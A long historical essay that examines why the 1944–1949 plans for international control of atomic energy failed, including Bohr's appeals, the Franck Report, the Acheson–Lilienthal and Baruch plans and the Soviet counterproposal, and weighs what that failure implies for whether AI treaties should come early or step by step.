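# What the failure of early nuclear control implies for the timing of AI treaties

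## The dispute over timing, and what happened in 1944–1949

International control was the 1940s term for placing atomic materials, plants and weapons under an international body or binding international rules. Scientists and officials began to propose it in 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb exploded. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a plan to the United Nations, but neither would accept the other's. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. None of the plans took effect, and the arms race their supporters had predicted followed.

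Writers on AI have looked to the years 1944–1949 for guidance on when to seek a treaty limiting the most powerful AI systems. Some conclude that governments must agree on one before the dangerous capability exists. Others conclude that ambitious early schemes fail, and that rivals make limited deals only after a common danger has frightened them.

The nuclear comparison is familiar in AI governance research. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to advise on AI. She searched only for works that make the comparison, so the figure cannot show what share of all AI governance research does. Few of the 43 focus on the 1940s. Hatz lists five on the early development of nuclear technology and the first attempts to govern it, and the rest deal with security strategy, international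 institutions or domestic safety rules. Some critics would drop the comparison altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

Hatz defends the analogy on the grounds that most authors do not need AI and nuclear weapons to be much alike. They take from the nuclear case a vocabulary, some warnings, and a license to discuss radical ideas. Advice about timing also needs a correct account of why nuclear control failed.

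### Two readings of one failure

On the act-early reading, nuclear control failed because it came too late, so governments should agree on AI limits before the dangerous capability exists. The best argument for this reading is that agreement becomes harder once one country owns a decisive weapon. The parties then need an order in which to disclose, admit inspectors and give up weapons, and every order leaves someone exposed along the way. Meanwhile, the owner finds uses for the weapon, and its rival decides it must have one too. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) document both in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. American planners, with too few troops to defend Europe, came to count on the bomb against a Soviet invasion, and Stalin committed fully to building his own after August 1945. Before the weapon exists, no government has a stockpile to surrender or a defense planned around one.

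For AI, this means signing limits now. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a technical reason for the same timing in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a halt before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. They argue that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that AI chips will have spread and that AI will be speeding up its own development. Either would make it harder to verify that each party is keeping the agreement.

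On the step-by-step reading, states do not open their territory to foreign inspectors over a hazard they have only read about. In 1946 leaders in Washington and Moscow had reasons to prefer bombs to a treaty, and the proposed scheme demanded so much that they had plenty to refuse. The agreements that lasted demanded less. They followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by which time the superpowers were approaching mutual vulnerability, where each rival can destroy the other and neither can prevent it. Hatz reports a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who hold that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons became possible only once the superpowers were mutually vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping the weapon's spread. They doubt that the major powers will find a similar basis for an AI agreement until they share some idea of what "AI stability" would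 be. On this reading, governments should make the small deals that are available now and leave the large one until rivals fear the same thing.

The two kinds of advice overlap. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet, and they include a staged plan for building up to it.

### From Bohr's appeals to the Soviet test

The dates below follow Zaidi and Dafoe.

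| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May–August 1944 | The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urges first Churchill and then Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on control. |
| September 1944 | Vannevar Bush and James Conant, senior US science officials, recommend sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections. They warn that other countries could catch up within four years. |
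| July–August 1945 | The United States tests an atomic bomb and drops two on Japan. The atomic monopoly begins: for the next four years only the United States has the weapon. |
| November 1945 | The Bush Plan lays out control in stages, with the United States giving up its bombs at the end. |
| December 1945 | The State Department's Cohen–Pasvolsky Plan loosens the order of those stages. At a conference in Moscow, Stalin agrees to a UN commission to study control. |
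| March 1946 | The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposes an international authority that would own the raw materials and run all dangerous atomic work. |
| June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents a tougher version, the Baruch Plan, as US policy. Days later Andrei Gromyko answers with a Soviet plan to ban and destroy the weapons first. |
| December 1946 | The Baruch Plan gets ten votes. The Soviet Union and Poland abstain, in effect a veto. |
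| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb, and the monopoly ends. |

Accounts differ on when the effort failed. Zaidi and Dafoe date the breakdown of the talks to the end of 1946, and they think the US administration had lost hope by the middle of that year and was negotiating for propaganda. The LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes negotiations continuing until the Soviet nuclear test in 1949, "effectively closing the window" for a central authority. The earlier date gives diplomats about sixteen months after Hiroshima to reach an agreement, rather than the whole period of the US nuclear monopoly. The post's author is unsure which lessons from this history matter most for AI.

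### Three meanings of "early"

Some of that uncertainty comes from the word "early", which can mean before anyone has the weapon, before a rival has it, or before arsenals are large.

The time before anyone had the weapon ended in July 1945. Only two of the proposals in the table, Bohr's and the Bush–Conant memorandum, came before then. The time before a rival had the weapon lasted until August 1949. The time before arsenals were large has no sharp end, but there were fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949, and more than 10,000 by 1959.

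When Baruch and Gromyko made their speeches in June 1946, the atomic bomb had existed for eleven months, only a few bombs existed, and the first Soviet test was three years away. These facts don't settle the dispute over timing. An advocate of acting early can argue that 1946 was too late, because the United States already had a weapon to give up and the Soviet Union had a lead to close. A defender of going step by step can argue that it was too early, because only one side had the bomb and neither government was frightened enough to make the concessions a treaty required.

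The advice to agree on AI limits early means agreeing before anyone has superintelligence. The events of 1946 cannot test this advice, because the United States already had the bomb. The only evidence from the bomb's history comes from the short period before the first test in July 1945, when private advisers made appeals that no government turned into an offer.

People living through such a period also do not know how long it will last. Bush and Conant's estimate of four years was fairly accurate, but one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably hold until 1956. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that this sort of confidence weakened the case for a deal, since officials who expected to stay ahead saw little to fear in a race. The uncertainty may be worse with AI. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps sees much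 of the danger in the long, ambiguous period before AI reaches general human ability, when rivals can easily misjudge each other. She suggests that faster development could be stabilizing, which neither reading recommends.

### What the step-by-step reading bundles together

The step-by-step reading combines the claims that ambition caused the failure, that rivals need a shared danger, and that they need rough parity. Each claim could be true without the others, and they lead to different advice.

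If early nuclear control failed because the proposals were too ambitious, a smaller offer might have worked in 1946, without waiting for a crisis. Stalin's agreement in December 1945 to a commission to study the question supports this view. But Zaidi and Dafoe describe an obstacle that many smaller schemes would also have faced. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its existence. They also find that the shock of the bomb and the war helped radical plans become official policy, which would not have happened in calmer times. Another possibility is that the problem was the weapon itself. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If that pattern holds, a less ambitious limit on the bomb would have met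 the same resistance.

The claim about shared danger is ambiguous, because it could refer to experiencing danger or to believing in it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. He cites Kennedy's reported estimate of at least a one-in-three chance that the Cuban crisis would have led to nuclear war. But he assumes a comparable belief about AI without a comparable crisis, partly because leading AI figures in the United States and China have signed a statement ranking the risk alongside nuclear war. Governments can negotiate now if expert warnings are enough to create that belief, but if it takes a near-disaster, they have to wait for one and risk an actual disaster. The 1940s are evidence against any simple version of the claim. Hiroshima had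 demonstrated the danger vividly, but fear was missing among the people making the decisions in 1946. As far as historians can tell, Stalin did not much fear the bomb.

Parity is a separate condition from fear, since two governments can be equally armed and unafraid. Zaidi and Dafoe include equality in both nuclear and conventional forces among the changes that might have made a bargain possible, because equals can more easily find a symmetrical one. This part of the step-by-step reading conflicts directly with acting early, because if the weaker side has to catch up first, the treaty cannot come before the rival has the weapon. For AI, Finke puts China's models about seven months behind those of the United States, which is closer to parity than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946. Someone who thinks parity was the missing condition could therefore favor negotiating today,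 while someone who thinks fear was missing could favor waiting.

### How to judge what might have happened

Both readings depend on counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if some past event or decision had been different. The act-early reading depends on the claim that an offer to Stalin before July 1945 could have led to control. The step-by-step reading depends on the claim that it could not have, and that no offer of such scope would have worked until the rivals had been through something like the Cuban missile crisis. Neither claim can be tested by experiment. But Levy (2015) points out in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* that historians cannot avoid such claims, because saying that one thing caused another implies that events would probably have gone differently without it.

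In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin drew up rules for judging counterfactuals, and Levy revised those rules. Three requirements matter most for the nuclear case.

The change to the historical record should be small. A few different ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2000, with little else about the world changed. But whatever produced a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would have altered so much else that nobody could trace the consequences. Levy also favors choices that leaders came close to making. An option they rejected because they thought its drawbacks were too great does not count as a small change. Bohr did put his idea to Roosevelt, so Roosevelt had the option, but archival evidence is needed to establish how close he came to taking it.

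The imagined world should also be consistent with known facts, so Stalin must still have his suspicions and his spies at the moment of divergence. The supporting assumptions must be consistent with one another, too. Levy's example is the economic historian Robert Fogel, who argued that America without railroads would have done nearly as well, in part because the automobile would have come sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a country able to build automobiles would have been able to build railroads.

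Finally, each step from the change to the outcome should be traceable and rest on some regularity that holds elsewhere. There should also be few steps, because each one lowers the chance of reaching the outcome. Suppose an early approach to Moscow succeeds only if Stalin believes it, the two sides agree on staging, both admit inspectors, the legislatures and ministries go along, and the treaty survives the quarrels over Europe. If each step has a generous 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it have happened, the chance of getting through all five is 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

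Even if a control treaty had been signed in 1946, later events might have undone it. Levy warns that such events can return history to its old course, and quotes McGeorge Bundy, the US national security adviser, on the 1965 attack at Pleiku that preceded escalation in Vietnam. Bundy said that Pleikus "are like streetcars", meaning that another would be along shortly. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that a treaty would soon have broken down, because monitoring was so hard and relations were changing so fast.

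Neither side does better on all of these tests. Imagining that Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 requires only a small change to history, which Levy prefers. One historian has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating, but we can only guess what they would have done about the bomb. Imagining nuclear and conventional parity in 1946 requires a huge change, which makes it a poor counterfactual, even though equals may bargain more easily. Later negotiations between rivals who were more equal are a better test of that idea.

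Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, objects to putting too much weight on keeping counterfactual changes small. A far-fetched change can still identify a real cause, though it lacks similar cases to check it against. Tetlock and Belkin were disturbed that each school of thought tends to produce counterfactuals that support its own views. This worries Virmajoki less, and he would map the possible pasts that each theory allows. That approach is sensible for understanding history but less helpful to a government that has to decide when to seek a treaty.

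### One case, several sufficient causes

Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the episode is, to some extent, a single observation, and that one large shock to the decision-makers could have changed the result. They therefore advise against relying on the outcome and instead examine how officials formed beliefs, took in information and planned. The failure alone is equally consistent with the attempt at control having been too late, too ambitious or too unequal.

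They conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes, each sufficient, so removing one would not have prevented it. They think better policymaking would probably not have been enough without radically different political circumstances. This is awkward for both camps, because an earlier offer would still have run into Stalin's dislike of foreign inspectors, and a smaller one would still have run into the American wish to keep the bomb. Acting early may still help, but the nuclear case gives no example of it being enough.

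There is reason to be cautious even about this verdict. Levy cites evidence that people who know an outcome judge it to have been more likely all along, and he gives the end of the Cold War as an example of an event that seemed improbable beforehand and overdetermined afterward. Zaidi and Dafoe also had far more history to draw on for Washington than for Moscow, and the record is thinnest on what Stalin would have accepted, which much of the case for inevitable failure depends on.

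## Approaches to Moscow before and just after Hiroshima, 1944–1945

Several people in London and Washington wanted to ask Stalin what he would accept, and Niels Bohr began pressing for this more than a year before the first atomic test. On the act-early reading, the two countries might have avoided an arms race if Washington had told Moscow about the bomb before using it and offered a direct bargain over its control. Truman told Stalin something at Potsdam in July 1945 but offered no bargain.

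### Bohr's reasons for asking early

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England that the Anglo-American bomb project was already far along. He argued for approaching the Soviet Union in memoranda of July 1944 and March 1945. He published long extracts from both in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950).

He began by claiming that the American lead could not last, because production methods would get simpler and any country with enough industry would be able to build bombs. Guarding against secret bomb-making would then require opening every major technical enterprise, including military ones, to international supervision. No government would agree to that without a guarantee of common security in return, and none could judge whether the others were sincere until they all discussed what each would concede.

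While the bomb was unfinished, the United States and Britain could make the proposal "in a spirit of friendly advice". If they waited until their preparations were well advanced, it would look like coercion. Bohr didn't think they had to reveal much to begin. They could ask what their allies would do if the possibilities of atomic physics, which scientists everywhere knew in outline, turned out to be real.

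J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, explained Bohr's thinking in a 1964 talk that Meade (2023) edited as *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Bohr expected the wartime alliance to break up after the war, and he knew that openness would be very hard for the Soviet Union. He hoped that an early offer of scientific and industrial partnership, made to an ally that had suffered invasion, might change Soviet policy. He said much less about how control would work. He suggested a standing committee of experts, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that his 1944 proposal did not cover staging, verification or what would happen to existing plants.

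### The refusal at Hyde Park

Churchill's meeting with Bohr in May 1944 went so badly that Bohr could hardly talk. Roosevelt gave him a long hearing in late August, and Bohr came away greatly encouraged. Less than a month later, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's estate in New York, and agreed on a secret memorandum, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). They rejected the suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the bomb with a view to international control. They agreed to keep developing it together after the war, and called for inquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

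Bohr had not proposed informing the world. By Oppenheimer's account, he wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk privately to Stalin, and thought the public could wait until there was both an agreement and a working bomb. Vannevar Bush misunderstood him too. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), which records a White House conversation on September 22, summarizes Bohr's ideas as immediate disclosure, use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace kept by Anglo-American control of the weapon. The last was nearly the opposite of what Bohr wanted. Roosevelt wanted to know whether Bohr was trustworthy, and how Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court justice who had arranged Bohr's meeting with Roosevelt, had heard of the project.

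A clearer explanation might not have changed the outcome. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Churchill wanted an Anglo-American monopoly to secure the postwar peace, and Roosevelt told Bush that he favored complete exchange with Britain after the war. In any case, Roosevelt could not have gone to Stalin alone, because the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 barred either country from giving a third party information about the bomb without the other's consent.

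Secrecy also kept officials from examining the decision. Roosevelt did not show any of his advisers the memorandum. When he died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. It came with a covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Truman, who had only just learned that the bomb project existed, did not know about the agreement.

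Bush left the September meeting alarmed at how little Roosevelt had thought about the Soviet Union. He and James Conant sent Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, the September 30 memorandum recommending scientific exchange and inspection. Under their plan, an international organization would have had unimpeded access to laboratories, factories and military facilities throughout the world. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, notes that two historians trace the memorandum to Bush and Conant's worry that Roosevelt was "cavalier" about keeping a monopoly. But neither Bush nor Stimson ever forwarded it to Roosevelt. Bush and Conant partly got around the secrecy by working openly on controls for biological weapons. *Biological Warfare Vannevar Bush's Entering Wedge* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how they privately meant these controls as a trial run for the rules they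 would recommend for the bomb.

### The Franck Report and Potsdam

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials, to advise on the bomb's use and postwar policy. Its members and advisers disagreed about how long the American monopoly would last and how to use it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to push ahead with production and use the monopoly to make Moscow more manageable. Stimson told Truman on June 6 that the United States should disclose no secrets until international control was in place. When Bush and Conant brought the committee a paper on control through the United Nations, everyone, including Bush and Conant, agreed to put off discussing it until after the Potsdam conference, according to Atomic Archive's *Notes of the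 Interim Committee Meeting*.

Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory thought the first use of the bomb would decide whether control was possible. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) predicted that a race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon unless governments reached an agreement. Other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years. They believed the Soviet Union would want an agreement, because it too would dread losing its cities, and that only mistrust could prevent one. A surprise attack on Japan would deepen that mistrust. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, then offering to give it up if others joined in controlling it.

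Unlike Bohr, the Franck Report described ways to verify an agreement. Resident inspectors could ration uranium ore at the mines to keep any country from separating bomb material on a large scale, though this would rule out nuclear power. A second method, which required more trust, would let countries produce as much as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound of uranium.

The Franck Report argued that if international control was unlikely, the United States should avoid even demonstrating the bomb, because rivals would enter the race more reluctantly while they had to guess whether the weapon worked. This is a real objection to Bohr's plan, because if Stalin had listened to an early approach and then refused the bargain, the approach might have started the race sooner.

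James Franck took the report to Washington on June 12 but did not get to see Stimson, according to the Nuclear Museum. A panel of senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, rejected the demonstration because they doubted it would persuade Japan to surrender. But the panel wanted the United States to talk to its allies before using the bomb. On June 21 the Interim Committee agreed that Truman should tell the Soviets about the weapon and might suggest later discussions on making it an aid to peace.

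On July 24, 1945, eight days after the first test, Truman walked over to Stalin at Potsdam without his own interpreter and mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He said nothing about future talks. Stalin, whose spies had already told him about the bomb, answered that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan.

### Stimson's offer and the cabinet debate

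Stimson's view of the bomb had changed several times by then. In May he had called it a possible "master card" in diplomacy with Moscow. At Potsdam in July he advised Truman to go slowly and to consider using the American monopoly on the bomb to change the character of the Soviet state. By September 11 he had decided that such pressure would fail. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he warned that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet suspicion and drive Moscow to build its own bomb.

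He proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stop making and improving atomic bombs. The United States would impound the ones it had if all three governments promised never to use one without the consent of the others. They might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. He wanted Washington to make the offer directly, with British backing, because he doubted that Moscow would take a large international conference seriously. He thought the Soviets would need between four and twenty years to make a bomb, and that the exact number mattered less than whether they were willing partners by then. He accepted that his approach might help them build one a little sooner.

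Stimson's memorandum proposed the most concrete bargain anyone in Washington had yet put to a president, but it did not provide for inspection. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), Stimson's successor, Robert Patterson, told colleagues in October that the plan included a right of visitation, but the memorandum contains no such right.

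The cabinet discussed the subject on September 21, after Byrnes had left for London. According to minutes published by the State Department, Byrnes told colleagues on October 10 that he had begged Stimson not to recommend that Truman raise international consultation with Congress.

The Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) records that six speakers plainly agreed with Stimson in his absence, including Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. Three opposed him, led by Fred Vinson of the Treasury, and three more wanted to wait, one of them suggesting six months.

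But the meeting was mostly about whether to share a secret. Vinson objected to giving everything and receiving nothing, and Truman replied that he was thinking only of exchanging scientific knowledge. The notes record no discussion of halting production or impounding bombs. Press coverage confused the proposal further. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret* repeated a *New York Times* report that Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, had proposed revealing the secret of the bomb to Russia. In his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Patterson pointed out that Stimson had not recommended revealing how to make the weapon.

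When Byrnes returned, he said he wanted to see whether the powers could "work out a decent peace" before any talks on the bomb. Oppenheimer told him someone should have approached Stalin a month earlier. Byrnes answered that American representatives could barely get around Romania and Bulgaria, so free inspection inside the Soviet Union was hard to imagine. Oppenheimer conceded that the situation was pretty bad. In December Byrnes went to Moscow with a plan for a UN commission, the kind of general scheme Stimson had advised against.

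### The case for a lost opportunity

Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that the Cold War might not have happened if Acheson's push for international control in 1946 had succeeded. He blames its failure on fading memories of wartime collaboration and the growing confrontation between the superpowers. On this account, delay made agreement harder, which supports approaching Moscow quickly. But the opportunity Chace describes came after Hiroshima, when the United States already had the weapon, so his account is weaker evidence for seeking a treaty before the capability exists.

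Bohr's version has some advantages over Stimson's. In 1944 the United States had no atomic bombs to give up and had not yet used one on a city, and it was still fighting the same enemy as the Soviet Union. Relations then got worse. Zaidi and Dafoe cite evidence from the historian Vladislav Zubok that Truman's cancellation of lend-lease, the wartime aid program, may have pushed Moscow toward acting alone.

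The timing of the Soviet program also fits the case. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, drew Stalin's attention to the American and British plans in early 1942, according to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Yet Stalin did not order a crash program until August 1945, after Hiroshima. An offer in 1944 would have reached him before that commitment, and the Chicago scientists had predicted that the first use of the weapon would set off the race. But the delay may also mean that Stalin was not yet convinced the bomb mattered, in which case he had little reason to open his country to inspectors to prevent a race.

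### What Stalin knew, and what he wanted

Because Soviet spies had already obtained much of the secret, Bohr's plan to tell Stalin about the project would have given less away. Bohr may have counted on this. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he knew that the Russians had been aware of the project since 1942, and in 1944 he took an invitation from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa as a sign of their interest in atomic energy. Stalin's spies could also have helped him check whether the Americans were being honest.

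But telling Stalin about the project would have earned Washington little gratitude. He knew that his allies had been hiding it from him, and he could have taken a late admission as a maneuver. He was also already getting information through espionage, without having to make concessions. American officials began discovering this espionage in 1943, which made it harder for them to trust Moscow, although historians disagree about how much it affected policy.

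The historians who have worked most closely on Soviet policy doubt that an offer would have succeeded. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Holloway warns that Stalin's careful attention to the later UN talks does not show that he thought agreement possible, or even desirable. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, on whom Zaidi and Dafoe rely, find that Stalin expected to catch up with the Americans or offset their bombs with larger conventional forces. To him, "scientific exchange" meant extracting what the Americans knew. He was also willing to spend heavily on his own bomb. By one of Zubok's estimates, the Soviet program cost more in absolute terms than the American one.

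These findings count heavily against Stimson's proposal, which reached Truman after Stalin had ordered the crash program. They count less against an offer in 1944, because most of them concern how Stalin behaved after the United States had used the bomb. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate in the later talks, recalled forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If so, Stalin refused partly because of how he judged American intentions, which Bohr wanted to settle early.

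Oppenheimer admired Bohr but thought that nothing in Stalin's behavior gave "any shred of hope". He still defended the idea of approaching Moscow, because Bohr meant it to change the situation in which both governments made their choices, and because he believed it might at least have cured Americans of their delusions about secrecy.

### What Soviet archives could settle

Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that before things opened up in the late 1980s, he had little to work from except official statements, opaque military writing and what the US government released. Soviet documents can establish what Stalin's spies reported and when, what he ordered, and how he instructed his diplomats. New documents might show whether Stalin learned of the Hyde Park agreement, or whether anyone in Moscow discussed how to respond if the Americans proposed control. A 1944 note in which he dismissed any such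 deal in advance would badly damage the case that an opportunity was lost.

Even a complete archive could not contain Stalin's answer to an offer he never received. His orders from after August 1945 may not show how he would have responded earlier, because by then he had seen what the bomb did and how little his allies had told him. Instructions to negotiators are also hard to interpret, because a government may hide its minimum terms even from its own diplomats. The reviewer of *Stalin and the Bomb* adds that Holloway assumes Stalin made all the key decisions himself, so the book reveals little about how rivalries among the Soviet leaders affected them.

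### How plausible an early bargain was

Levy prefers counterfactuals that make small changes to the record, ones that leaders nearly made, and the 1944 version fits that standard least well. Roosevelt heard Bohr out and then signed an agreement to do the reverse. He may have refused something Bohr had never proposed, but he also wanted a partnership with Britain that left Moscow out. Because of the Quebec Agreement, Churchill would have had to change his mind too.

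Very little would have had to change at Potsdam for Truman to mention future talks to Stalin. The Interim Committee had already suggested it, and the two men were meeting in person. But mentioning talks would not have amounted to offering a bargain, and the United States was about to destroy two cities. In September 1945 Truman had a proposal for a real bargain, and half the cabinet seemed to like its author's approach. An American offer was now more plausible than it had been at Potsdam, but Stalin had since ordered his program, which made his acceptance less plausible.

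The later steps are no easier to trace. Stalin would have had to trust governments that had deceived him. The Americans were already building plants in 1944, so the two sides would have needed terms for those before any bomb existed. Truman and Byrnes would have inherited any agreement with Roosevelt within months, and Byrnes saw the monopoly as a source of leverage. Bohr answered that a sincere approach might change how all these people behaved. That is possible, but he could not point to an earlier case of a government opening its military industry in response to such an offer.

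An early approach to Stalin therefore looks unlikely to have prevented the arms race. It might more plausibly have made the race slower or less hostile. But Washington and London never offered him a bargain before Hiroshima, so historians rely mostly on what he did after August 1945 to infer that he would have refused.

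## The control plans of 1946 and why they failed

In December 1945 the United States persuaded Stalin to accept a UN commission on atomic energy, but it had no detailed plan to present to the commission. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study the problem. The committee gave the work to five consultants: two engineers who were executives at large companies, a telephone company president, Oppenheimer, and David Lilienthal, who ran the government's Tennessee Valley Authority. They finished in March 1946, after seven weeks. Their plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, became the basis of the American offer in June.

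### An authority that would own the mines

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected a system in which countries would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Nuclear power and nuclear bombs need the same ore and many of the same plants, so inspectors would have to work out what a government meant to do with material it was allowed to have. One plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Inspectors would also have to keep track of scientists, and probably students. The consultants doubted that good engineers would take such dreary work, and pointed out that inspectors couldn't search for a factory if they had never heard of the principle it worked on.

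The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking dangerous nuclear work away from governments. A UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the refineries and every plant able to make bomb material. It would also research nuclear explosives so that no government could get ahead of it. Governments and companies could still operate research reactors and some power reactors, under license and with fuel leased from the Authority.

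This made an inspector's job much easier. Any uranium mine or separation plant outside the Authority's hands would be illegal, whatever its owner said it was for, so finding one would itself be a warning. Baruch later relied on the same reasoning, under which a government would be in clear violation merely for possessing an enrichment plant (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The consultants thought a secret program running from mine to bomb would be too large to hide. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to let inspectors in.

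To guard against a government seizing the Authority's property, the consultants proposed spreading its plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one country took over those on its soil, the others would still have theirs, which would give them time to respond. This also meant that a breakdown would leave several countries with plants for making bomb material, when in 1946 only the United States had them. The consultants accepted that any form of control would probably shorten the American monopoly, which they expected to fade within five to twenty years anyway.

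The consultants made two technical assumptions that proved wrong. First, they considered some reactors safe in national hands because the Authority would "denature" the fuel, treating it so that nobody could use it in a bomb without a major effort. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not technically possible. Second, their plan to control the mines assumed that uranium was scarce. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that by the 1950s prospectors had found too much uranium for the plan to work. A treaty signed in 1946 might therefore have needed major changes within ten years. The consultants did expect surprises, and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing the line between safe and dangerous work.

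### What Baruch changed

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the UN commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. In his speech of June 14, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority, its control over raw materials and the idea of the danger signal, but he reduced what the Authority would own and left more of the mining and refining to private industry.

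Baruch's main addition was that governments would agree in advance on penalties for having a bomb, separating bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against itself, but Baruch said, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the whole system, including the penalties, was working.

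The veto became the main public quarrel, although Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, explained in September 1946 that if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, however anyone voted at the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and add that Baruch had argued the point so forcefully to the American public that he could not easily give it up.

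The veto mattered more to Moscow. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any control agency to be American in practice. Without the veto, a majority friendly to Washington would have had legal authority to punish the Soviet Union.

### Gromyko's counterproposal

The Soviet Union answered five days after Baruch's speech with Gromyko's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), which put disarmament first. Signatories would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two UN committees would then deal with scientific exchange and compliance. Both would answer to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

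Each government would also punish violators within its own borders, so a government that broke the treaty would have to prosecute itself. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing earlier bans that had failed, including those on poisoning wells and on certain explosive projectiles, as Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* records. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that Moscow did not expect the Americans to accept, but wanted the propaganda and perhaps a chance to learn more about the American program.

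### The vote of December 1946 and the end of the talks

By October Skobeltsyn worried that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any kind of verification. He urged Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to take a more active line. On October 28 Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the General Assembly as a device for keeping the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might also find atomic bombs, "and perhaps something else".

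According to cables that Holloway describes for the Wilson Center, Molotov asked Stalin on November 7 for permission to propose permanent control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. This was a real change from Gromyko's June proposal, which contained little about verification. But the inspectors would work within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto.

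On December 30, the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Gromyko had withdrawn from the discussions on December 17, saying he needed more time for study. When he rejoined the debate, he spoke in English and had copies of his remarks handed out, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. He objected that the American recommendations did not fully match the disarmament resolution the General Assembly had just passed.

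OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947". The commission continued its work, and in March 1947 the Security Council asked it for a second report. Late in 1948 Moscow instructed its delegates that national quotas for atomic production, which Britain and the United States favored, were useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

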